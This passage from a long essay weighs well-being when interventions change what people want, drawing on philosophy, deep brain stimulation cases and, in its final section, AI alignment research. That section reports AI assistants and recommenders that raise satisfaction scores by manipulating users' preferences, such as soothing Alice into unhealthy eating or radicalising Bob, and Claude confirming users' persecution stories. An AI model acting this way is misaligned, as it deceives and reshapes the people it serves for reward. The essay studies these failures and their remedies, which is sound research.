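If Ines's implant affected only her motivation, she would sit in the armchair while her hedonic systems still favoured the mountains, and giving those systems extra weight would help her. But an implant could alter the hedonic systems too, and the extra weight would then favour the armchair. Tomasik allows that a system overriding pleasure may deserve to win if it is a genuine part of the "neural electorate" and not "voter fraud". An implanted wish looks like fraud, but a depressed patient's renewed interest in her friends after treatment might look like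 fraud too.

Tomasik also worries that his view could be used to override people's choices. Suppose a person's neurons would on the whole accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but he refuses. Tomasik wouldn't force him to accept. If the person wanted the kick and the trip, but his neurons would dislike the kick more than they enjoyed the rides, Tomasik would be more inclined to stop him. Weights alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases, so Tomasik seems to rely on something else, perhaps a stronger duty to prevent harm than to provide pleasure. He adds that outsiders may understand a person less well than she does herself, and that authoritarian leaders could abuse the power to second-guess people.

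In the end, Tomasik leans towards counting idealised preferences. He wants others to help him get what he cares about, and thinks he should treat them the same way. He writes that if they simply made him as happy as possible, they would remove his concern about suffering and fill him with drugs. He is judging that intervention by the preferences he has before it changes them.

Any fixed weights would keep the engineer from changing the standard, but someone has to choose them. Marta should refuse the drug if pleasure has a weight of 0.5, but take it if the weight is 0.6. She might reasonably ask why another person's moral view should settle what is good for her.

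Average weights from a survey of the whole population would be less arbitrary, and a drug that changed one person would barely affect them. A popular drug could still change the result. If everyone started with a weight of 0.2 on pleasure and moved to 0.8 after taking the drug, the average would favour giving it to the rest once about 60 per cent of people had taken it. Researchers could prevent this by keeping the weights from a survey run before the drug existed, but they would then be judging Marta's life by what other people used to care about.

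### Giving one element priority

Another drawback of fixed weights is that enough satisfied preferences can outweigh any amount of pain. In *Pleasure, Pain, and Pluralism about Well-Being*, Lin (2024) describes a person who never feels any pleasure and spends two years in unrelenting agony. It seems there must be a limit to how well such a life can go. Suppose pleasure has a weight of 0.8, preference satisfaction has a weight of 0.2, and the agony scores −1,000. The agony then takes 800 points from the person's well-being. But 5,000 satisfied preferences of strength 1 would add 1,000 points, bringing the total to 200. The desire machine could easily supply that many.

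We could prevent this by giving pleasure and pain some priority. For example, a life with no pleasure and at least a certain amount of pain might never rise above some level of well-being, however many preferences the person satisfied. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, argues that such a threshold has implausible results. Two lives without pleasure could differ only by a tiny amount of pain, with one just below the pain threshold and the other exactly on it. If we add the same enormous amount of preference satisfaction to both, the first can become as good as we like while the second stays limited. It is hard to believe that so little pain could make one life vastly better than the other. Pummer considers requiring a minimum amount of pleasure as well, but two nearly identical lives could still fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

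Pummer treats this as a challenge for anyone who thinks that something besides pleasure is good for people in itself, and as an argument for hedonism. A theorist could avoid the sudden jump by capping what preference satisfaction contributes to every life, including happy ones, but then someone who had already achieved a great deal would gain almost nothing from achieving more.

Strict priority is simpler. If pleasure always comes first and preferences only break ties, Marta should take the drug, because it raises her pleasure from 4 to 8. She should take it even if it raised her pleasure only to 4.1, although she would lose the book. If preferences come first and pleasure breaks ties, she should refuse it based on the preferences she has before taking it, but an engineer could change that result by giving her new preferences.

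### Approving only changes that improve both scores

A more cautious rule is to approve an intervention only if it raises both pleasure and preference satisfaction. We then don't need to know the weights, because aP + bS rises whenever P and S both rise, as long as a and b are positive and stay fixed. Marta's drug raises her pleasure but lowers her preference score, so we would not approve it under this rule, whether we use her old weights or her new ones.

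We still have to decide which preferences count toward the preference score. The table applies the rule to Ines's implant, in the version that makes her both want and enjoy the armchair, and to two patients whose treatment for depression works.

| Intervention | Pleasure | Score by before-preferences | Score by after-preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's implant | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Treatment the patient wanted | Rises | Rises | Rises |
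| Treatment the patient refused because of her depression | Rises | Falls | Rises |

If we use after-preferences, the rule approves all three, and the engineer can get approval by installing the right wish. If we use before-preferences, it approves only the treatment that the patient wanted. That protects Ines, because the implant can't change what she used to want. But the rule then rejects the treatment that the other patient refused, just as it rejects Ines's implant, although most people would say that the patient recovered and Ines did not. Requiring improvement by both sets of preferences, as a designer might for software that changes its users, gives the same three results as using before-preferences alone.

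A gradual intervention could get around this rule, just as a slowed-down desire machine could get around the coherence test. To prevent that, a clinic would have to judge every dose by the preferences Ines had before the first one.

The rule doesn't settle whether Marta should take the drug, or any other case where one score rises and the other falls. It also ignores how much each score changes. It would leave open whether someone should accept a treatment that raised her pleasure from 1 to 9 but lowered her preference score from 8 to 7.9, just as it would for a treatment that gave her hardly any pleasure and ruined her plans.

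In practice, a rule like this favours the status quo, because a person usually stays as she is when a change isn't approved. Suppose Marta has a twin who was born with the temperament that the drug produces. The twin's life scores 8 for pleasure and 3 for preference satisfaction, and she could take a drug that would give her Marta's scores of 4 and 8. If we hold those scores fixed, the rule wouldn't approve either twin's drug. Each would keep the life she started with, although one of those lives may well be better.

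The results can also depend on how we group changes. One treatment might raise pleasure by 4 and lower the preference score by 1, and another might lower pleasure by 1 and raise the preference score by 4. The rule would approve neither alone, but if their effects added up, it would approve the two together, since both scores would rise by 3.

Economists face a similar problem when they compare what happens to different people. They call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Tomasik points out that making an unsympathetic billionaire buy a coat for a freezing homeless girl would not count, because the billionaire would rather keep the money. Most people would still want the girl to have the coat, because her gain is so much larger than the billionaire's loss. To reason the same way about a person's pleasure and preferences, we would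 have to compare the sizes of gains and losses, so we would need weights again.

There may be good reasons to favour the status quo when somebody else decides or when the change can't be reversed. If Marta can think clearly about the drug and stop taking it later, the choice can be hers, even though the rule doesn't determine whether she would be better off. A patient too ill to decide can't make that choice herself, and anyone who leaves her untreated is also deciding which life she will have.

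## How have doctors decided when brain stimulation changes what a patient wants?

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants thin electrodes in a patient's brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. Doctors use it mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). They can adjust the current without operating again. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, explain that most of the treatment's psychological effects depend on the current and fade within hours of switching it off. Doctors can therefore ask the same patient what she wants with the device on and with it off, which is impossible after most changes to a person's desires.

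### A request to be a "little happier"

A 33-year-old German man had suffered for many years from severe OCD and anxiety. Doctors had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and the stimulation had worked fairly well. When his battery needed replacing, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10. The table gives his answers, as reported in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*

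| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he broke into a huge smile and said it felt like being high on drugs. The two men settled on 3 volts, which left his happiness and anxiety at roughly normal levels and would not drain the battery too quickly. The next day, before going home, he said he felt fine but wanted a higher setting to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The patient gave in and agreed to regular check-ups, but he soon stopped coming, and his doctors lost track of him.

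Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?" They found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, even if they were healthy. They objected on practical grounds, because nobody had shown that it would benefit people, it could do serious harm, and it was expensive. Nautilus puts the cost at $20,000 for the equipment and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care.

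These are good reasons not to put electrodes in a healthy person's brain, but they are weaker reasons to refuse this man's request. He already had the electrodes, so the main extra expense would have come from the battery running down sooner. A few weeks at a slightly higher setting, with check-ups, might also have provided some of the missing evidence. The risk of harm is a stronger objection, because too much stimulation can turn a good mood into mania, and his anxiety had risen sharply at 5 volts.

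The three authors also pointed out that patients "don't decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker". Lone Frank, who wrote the Nautilus article, replied that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Cardiologists also know fairly clearly what heart rate is healthy, whereas it is hard to say when happiness stops being healthy.

The man made his request at 3 volts, in a roughly normal mood, so it is better evidence than the contentment Ines would report after her implant. Still, his experience of 4 volts the day before may have influenced the request. He wanted the change beforehand and would probably have enjoyed it and been glad of it afterwards. Even the rule that approves only changes that raise both pleasure and preference satisfaction might have allowed it. The main doubt is about his other preferences, since a man who feels wonderful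 whatever happens might stop bothering with his work or his friends.

### Happy, but with the same compulsions

Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a patient whom the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described in a newspaper interview. The young woman had OCD, and her compulsions did not diminish immediately after the operation. At one setting of the device, however, she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked Denys not to change it because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, "not to make you happy", and switched the device off.

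The treatment had worked by the standard of pleasure, at least while the feeling lasted, and by her after-preferences, since she asked to keep it. Her before-preferences are harder to apply. She presumably had the operation to get rid of her compulsions, and it had failed at that. But people with OCD want to be rid of their compulsions partly to stop being miserable, and her remark that she "finally" felt well suggests that she had wanted this for a long time. If so, the device had given her part of what she wanted, though not in the way she expected.

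Schermer judges the case by the philosopher L. W. Sumner's combined account of well-being. On this account, a person is doing well if she judges that her life is going well and also experiences it as satisfying. She must be informed about her circumstances, and her values must be her own. Schermer thinks the patient probably didn't meet these conditions. If she knew that a device was causing her mood and that she was as impaired as ever, she would probably conclude that her life had not really improved.

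That prediction is doubtful, because the patient seems to have known both things. She knew where her happiness came from, since she asked Denys to keep the settings, and she almost certainly noticed her compulsions. Schermer accepts that the device improved her well-being if she was well informed and still judged her life better with it. Her request is some evidence that she judged her life better that way.

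The device could still have given her values that were not her own. In Schermer's view, a changed outlook belongs to a person if she understands how it came about, nobody forced or secretly manipulated her into it, and she approves of it afterwards. Schermer would find it reassuring if the person also approved beforehand, or with the device off, but doesn't require this. Ines would meet these conditions if she had knowingly agreed to her implant, so Sumner's account doesn't break the circle if we use them to interpret it.

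Schermer concludes that Denys was probably justified, partly for reasons that don't depend on the patient's well-being. A competent patient may refuse treatment, but she can't require a doctor to provide whatever she wants. Neurosurgeons' skills are also scarce, and people might lose trust in doctors who seemed to be selling happiness. These reasons could justify switching off a device even if it benefited the patient.

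More recent evidence suggests that Denys may have acted too soon. For *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), Hemendinger, Thompson and colleagues interviewed ten OCD patients in a stimulation programme at the University of Colorado. Most said their mood had improved within weeks, and eight said their OCD had improved over the first three to six months. In an earlier study described in Discover, mood also improved first, and doctors chose settings partly by whether they immediately relieved low mood or anxiety. A patient who feels happy soon after surgery but still has her compulsions may therefore be in the early stages of recovery.

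### Consent before the operation

The most familiar safeguard is to ask for consent before implanting a device, which gives authority to the preferences the patient had before experiencing it. Meier and D'Sa argue that doctors should warn patients at this stage that stimulation may influence their later decisions, and should repeat the warning whenever they ask for consent to another treatment.

But consent to an operation doesn't settle what to do about an unexpected result. Denys's patient had agreed to treatment for her compulsions, and neither of them had planned for a setting that made her happy instead. Patients may also have mistaken expectations. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered stimulation for depression, told Nautilus about a woman with a past alcohol problem who went home after the operation and waited to feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that the device would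 only relieve her symptoms, and that she would have to decide for herself what to do with her life. Hemendinger and colleagues add that some patients realise only later that their illness had made it hard to understand what doctors told them before surgery.

An Emory University thesis, *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, proposes that patients and their caregivers describe the patient's personality and identity before surgery. Patients can return to these descriptions if their caregiver later thinks they have changed. The descriptions would be a better record of the earlier self than a signed consent form, but patients and caregivers would still have to decide whether a change was a loss or an improvement.

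### Asking again with the device off

Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask stimulated patients about important medical decisions twice, once with the device on and once with it off. This can show whether stimulation affects a patient's ability to make a decision at all, or leaves that ability intact but changes what she chooses.

Ruth, an imaginary patient, has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. She can have a simpler operation that would make her more comfortable, or a harder one that might remove the cancer. With the device on, her mood is low and she can't face the harder operation, but with it off she feels more confident and is willing to try it. In both states she understands her options and can weigh them, so her doctors could not use a test of her competence to decide which choice to follow.

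| What doctors could do if the answers conflict | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Follow the answer she gives in the device's usual state | She may need a different setting after the treatment |
| Follow her latest answer | She may have spent very little time in the state in which she gave it |
| Follow her earliest answer | She had the least time to think, and the law lets competent patients change their minds |
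| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state, then ask again | This takes a lot of time, and she may still disagree with herself |
| Redesign the treatments until she gives the same answer in both states | She may be left with too little choice |

Under each of the first three options, doctors follow the wishes of one self. The fourth comes closest to letting the two selves negotiate, but Meier and D'Sa point out that the patient must always read her recorded reasons with the device either on or off. If she still gives conflicting answers after considering both sets of reasons in both states, she has no neutral point of view from which to choose between them, which is the problem Bykvist describes. Meier and D'Sa don't say which option is best.

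Doctors in the Netherlands had to decide how to treat a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulation relieved his symptoms but made him manic. Medication could not control the mania. With the device off, he was competent to decide but bedridden, and his doctors could find no setting between the two extremes. They asked him what he wanted while the device was off, and he chose to have it switched on again and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

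His doctors let him decide in the only state in which he was legally competent to do so, and he chose stimulation. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, quotes the philosopher Walter Glannon, who calls this a paradox because an autonomous decision would take away the man's ability to make later ones. The choice was still reasonable if he cared more about moving freely than about thinking clearly. Some philosophers have suggested that he may have felt more like himself when stimulated, but Richter objects that this is speculation without testimony from the patient.

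If a patient loses a new interest when the device is off but doesn't object to it, there may be no conflict to resolve. Mr B., who had stimulation for OCD, became devoted to Johnny Cash's late recordings and bought all of Cash's records. He wanted and enjoyed the music while the device was on, and when it was off he lost interest but had no apparent objection to the music. His new taste seems to have been a harmless benefit, even though the device produced it.

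Switching the device off also doesn't return a patient to how she was before the operation, because she remembers having it on and her brain may have changed in ways that last after the stimulation stops. Doctors are most likely to be trying to change the desires of patients with psychiatric illnesses, but switching off may bring back the despair or anxiety that was distorting these patients' judgement. Meier and D'Sa therefore consider these checks less suitable for psychiatric patients, who might suffer extreme distress or become dangerous to themselves or others.

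### Trying a setting for a while

Doctors can also let a patient live with a setting and then reverse it. This approach relies on the judgment of someone who has experienced both conditions, and it separates the effects of the current from those of hope or surgery. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which researchers put electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of 16 people with severe OCD. After eight months of stimulation, they gave patients two weeks of real or sham stimulation in random order, without telling the patients or the assessors which was which.

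A trial like this can show that the device is causing a change, but not whether the change is good for the patient. Two weeks may be long enough to detect a change in mood, but too short to detect benefits that take months to appear or to show whether benefits last. Two of the ten Colorado patients said they no longer felt any effect from their stimulators.

Some changes also can't be reversed on demand. A 2018 case report, *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, describes mania that continued after stimulation stopped. Meier and D'Sa think effects that are reversible at first might eventually become permanent. A patient who has tried a setting for years may then be unable to return to the state she would need for a comparison.

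### Instructions for a later self

A patient can leave instructions in advance for what doctors should do if stimulation changes her, such as switching off the device if she becomes reckless. This gives her earlier self authority over her later one. Richter thinks such instructions could help when a patient falls into untreatable mania and can no longer decide for herself. But Richter argues that if stimulation had only changed her personality, removing the device against her will would be far too intrusive, even if she had asked for this beforehand.

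Similarly, under the law of England and Wales, an earlier decision can't bind a patient who is still competent. A patient is competent to make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it and communicate her choice. Ines could still do all of this after losing her love of climbing. Any instruction she had left to restore it would have no force, because the legal test is how well a person can reason about a decision, not where her desires came from.

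This seems right as a limit on what doctors may do to people. But it means that advance instructions, which work best against changes that destroy judgement, give little protection when a person's judgement is intact and only what they care about has changed.

### Looking at each part of life

Synofzik and his colleagues recommend examining how a raised mood affects each part of a patient's life, because it may help some parts and harm others. For instance, confidence might help a shy man make friends but also lead him to gamble. Under this approach, neither the patient's earlier self nor the changed one decides alone. Doctors and relatives can report what they see, and the patient can say how it feels.

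The Colorado interviews followed this approach, covering mood, work, family, hobbies, housing and other subjects. Eight of the ten patients said that life had improved after the operation. Many still struggled socially, and some wanted a job, friends or a home of their own. One recalled having had "no will to do anything, no desire, no excitement" before treatment. A patient like this has gained new desires and the ability to pursue them, but many remain unsatisfied, so counting only frustrations could make her recovery look like a setback.

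Questionnaires can miss such a recovery for a related reason. One patient felt "happier and more alive" after surgery, but their quality-of-life score had not risen. The patient explained that they now judged life more harshly. Hemendinger and colleagues conclude that for such patients "the scale has been reset".

Interviews also have a weakness. Six of the ten patients first said that their quality of life was poor or unchanged, but by the end all of them had mentioned improvements. The researchers attribute the first answers partly to a lack of insight. But the interviewer was the programme's own coordinator, and patients may have wanted to please someone involved in their care. Deciding that a patient's second answer shows more insight than her first also means choosing which of her views of her own life to believe.

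Relatives may see the changes differently from patients. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 Parkinson's patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, how the patient had changed since treatment began. Twelve patients and 13 relatives thought the patient had become less outgoing. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, a trait that includes trust and helpfulness, but several relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable. Participants were looking back over a median of four years, and the study had no untreated comparison group, so the disease or changes in medication could explain some of the reported changes. The disagreement still shows why a patient's approval of her new personality may not be enough, particularly if she cares about being kind to her family.

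Dramatic changes appear to be uncommon. A 2025 review, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, describes personality changes after stimulation as usually mild, temporary and manageable. According to another review, *Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery*, patients often say they feel like themselves again or can now choose "without OCD deciding for me". Treatment had already changed these patients when they said this, but many such patients wanted to escape their symptoms beforehand. The evidence is still thin, since 65 of the 77 works covered by *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, and only ten were interview studies.

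Clinical practice therefore offers a combined account several partial checks, but no single measure of welfare. Suppose Denys had left his patient's device on for six months. If she had still wanted that setting when he briefly switched the device off, and her family had seen her enjoying friends and work again, he could reasonably have called the treatment a success, even if some compulsions remained. But if she had gone on washing her hands for six hours a day and simply stopped minding, her pleasure would have counted in favor of the treatment and her earlier hopes against it. He could not have used these checks to determine how much happiness would make up for the hours spent washing.

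## What should an AI system do when it can change the preferences it serves?

When Denys's patient suddenly felt happy, he knew which device had changed her mood and could switch it off. Software that recommends videos or holds conversations, however, can change what people want without its designers intending or noticing it. Many of these systems are trained to raise a score based on signs of satisfaction, such as clicks, viewing time and ratings. A system can raise its score by serving people's existing preferences well or by making people easier to satisfy. Nobody has to program the second method, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score.

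*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging better habits, so the assistant supports her unhealthy eating. In the end she really is satisfied, though the Alice who made the request might have been horrified.

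### A scoring standard that the system can change

AI researchers often model a task as a series of steps. At each step, the system takes an action and receives a reward, a number that represents how well the action served the user. Usually one fixed reward function supplies all the numbers. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, written R_θ, with one for each state of mind θ that the person could be in. A state of mind includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a then affects both the state of the world s and the person's state of mind at the next step:

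(s, θ, a) → (s′, θ′)

The same person can now score the same event differently at different times, so a designer has to choose which θ to use for each step.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original outlook. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist. For simplicity, we can count doing nothing as zero.

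| Number of showings | Total by Bob's preferences at each step | Total by his original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 |

If we score each step by Bob's preferences at that time, which is roughly Bykvist's diagonal rule applied moment by moment, influencing him becomes worthwhile from the third step. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come close to this method, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when she makes it.

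Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of the result in Bob's case, for cases with two possible sets of preferences where the change can't be undone. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by making the change.

Planning only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, since the system would gain nothing by influencing him. But it would encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust later recommendations less, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

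We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. They could equally describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, so a designer can't identify the right objective from the structure alone.

### How the original preferences become locked in

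Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences gives a sensible answer if he starts with his ordinary outlook. The system would leave him alone, since even ten showings would score −1,000.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences. It will score each conspiracy theory it shows him at +100 and keep showing him more. If he lost interest, the system would score highest by drawing him back in, regardless of what he now wanted. Asking him again every few months might not help, because a man who sees conspiracy theories every day will probably say he wants more of them. A therapy chatbot could similarly harm a patient who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when it first learned what he valued.

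Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences will last. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that judged outcomes only by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate each step of his new life at −10.

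### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so manipulation can pay off in a single step |
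| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Can lock them in, or pursue them after she has come to hate the result |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would probably have had by then without the system | Can't help her improve on that course, and may still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Rules out welcome changes, and often leaves little except inaction |
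| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Allows quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Chatbot training resembles the second objective when developers ask people to compare finished answers. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so flattery or a misleading air of authority can influence the judgement that determines the reward. A single showing to Bob would score +100 on this objective, because he would already be a conspiracy theorist when he judged it.

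The natural shifts objective would help Alice if she was likely to become less anxious about food anyway, since the assistant could take that change into account. But it would not reward the assistant for helping someone overcome a prejudice they would otherwise have kept. The privileged objective doesn't have this limit, but the designer must know which preferences are right.

### The unanimity rule

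Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every set of preferences the person could reach must rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. In symbols, a policy π, which is a complete plan for how the system will act, passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the total reward that the policy can be expected to produce, as scored by θ. "Pareto" refers to how the designer chooses among the policies that pass. She must pick one that can't be improved by some set of preferences without being made worse by another.

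The rule could allow a lot of influence. If a language app made a user keener on Spanish, and all her possible selves thought she was better off for it, the app would pass. With Bob, the rule forbids even one showing, because it scores −100 on his original preferences. The only option that passes in his case is doing nothing, which the rule always allows.

This rule is stricter than requiring an intervention to improve a person's life by both her preferences before it and her preferences after it, because it also gives a veto to selves she may never become. Suppose an app recommends novels to a woman who asked for them, but could also turn her into someone who hated novels. That possible self would rate the recommendations as worse than doing nothing, so the rule would forbid them even if the app had no tendency to change her this way. In general, the rule would allow a system to do less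 for people the more it could change them.

Some of that caution is reasonable for a very persuasive system. But it could stop a chatbot from helping a depressed man who is convinced that nothing is worth doing. The rule that pleasure and preference satisfaction must both rise has the same problem. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers must either risk doing too little or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

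The model also leaves out some preferences that could help with that decision. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes higher-order preferences from preferences about how one's preferences are formed. A student might be happy for a tutor to make her love mathematics through good teaching, but not through flattery or hidden rewards. In the model, a person can express such wishes only indirectly, through the scores she gives the system's actions.

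### Limiting how far a system may move people

Instead of requiring every possible self to agree, a designer could limit how much the system changes anyone. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably influence preferences, and that the unanimity rule would too often recommend inaction. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to several constraints. The one most relevant here compares the preferences she is expected to have with those she would be expected to have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step t, the system must satisfy

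Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where δ and B are limits set in advance. Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control the speed of change and the second to control its total size.

The formulas do something slightly different. Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the previous step, so the first limit caps the distance and allows a sudden jump of any size up to δ. The second adds up the distance at every step, so it penalises changes that last. Suppose each step is a week, δ is 10 and B is 40. A tutor who makes a pupil permanently 2 points keener on mathematics uses up the whole allowance in 20 weeks, while an app that causes a three-week obsession of 9 points uses only 27 of the 40. Limiting the speed of change would require comparing successive weeks.

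The formulas also compare the preferences that each policy produces on average, so they can miss influence whose direction depends on chance. A feed that was equally likely to push a moderate user to either political extreme might leave the average unchanged, and the formulas would then measure no influence.

A system also shouldn't create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. She should be able to endorse what happened, judging by her final preferences. The system shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The endorsement requirement wouldn't rule out Ines's implant, because she endorses the armchair afterwards, but a limit on distance would.

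The same limit could also stop the depressed man's recovery. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline for problems such as addiction, where the existing course is harmful. For education, they suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline. By analogy, a designer could compare a chatbot for depression with a good therapist, which would make a large change acceptable. But the designer would have decided that recovery was good before calculating anything. The framework also leaves δ, B and the measure of distance unspecified, so it is a research plan and not yet a rule a company could apply.

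### Do recommender systems change what people want?

The best evidence that a feed can change people's opinions comes from an experiment on the social network X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to use either an algorithmic or a chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, or about an eighth of the usual spread of views.

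Users who switched the algorithm off did not move comparably in the other direction. One likely reason is that people who had the algorithm started following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. This is a serious difference from brain stimulation, because doctors can often turn off a stimulator and ask the patient again, while turning off a feed may not restore the user's earlier opinions.

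The researchers found no significant effect on users' subjective well-being in either direction, and the effect on their party loyalties was close to zero. If the well-being result is right, measuring happiness would not have revealed that the feed was changing anyone. The result also gives no reason to think that the change left users better or worse off.

Higher engagement doesn't always mean that a system has created a new want. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to sleep by promoting clips between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities encouraged them to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers think that users already liked celebrity videos and that the campaign let the recommender detect this.

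On that explanation, the recommender got better at satisfying an existing preference. But many of those users may also have wanted to sleep, and viewing time records only the preference they acted on. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) add that repeated choices may reflect earlier exposure as well as an independent preference. They recommend following people over time, because a series of posts or answers can cause harm even if each one is harmless.

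Users could try to correct the algorithm, but Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, shows why this may be hard. In this mathematical model, a person deliberately decides whether to start something, but impulse determines how long she continues. Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works and listens to it for 10 minutes at a time, but when she plays her favourite singer, she gets distracted and listens for 30. An algorithm that maximises listening time will recommend the singer unless she refuses more than two-thirds of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, which is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. Otherwise the algorithm steers her towards the singer. Even a slightly inconvenient "not this" button could reduce how far ahead she must plan.

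### Chatbots that people miss more and enjoy less

For chatbots, there is now direct evidence about both wanting and liking. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal, and assigned the versions at random.

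In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people liked the cold versions more than they had at first. People with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and said they had a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points. Their mood after a conversation was about 2.5 points better on average, but this benefit also faded. After a month, the researchers found no difference in emotional or social health.

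About 23 per cent of all participants came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less. The warm versions weren't responsible for most of this, since they raised the rate by only about 4 percentage points compared with the cold ones. Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people may feel sad at the end of a holiday without craving another. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The rise in participants' intention to find AI companionship is stronger evidence that the chatbots had changed what they wanted.

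Approval ratings can mislead for a different reason. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against her values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word, and a few users later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

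Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, so a developer couldn't rely on approval to train the problem away. The harmful element may not have caused the higher approval, since people who ask for personal advice may give more generous ratings.

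### What a measure of pleasure would add

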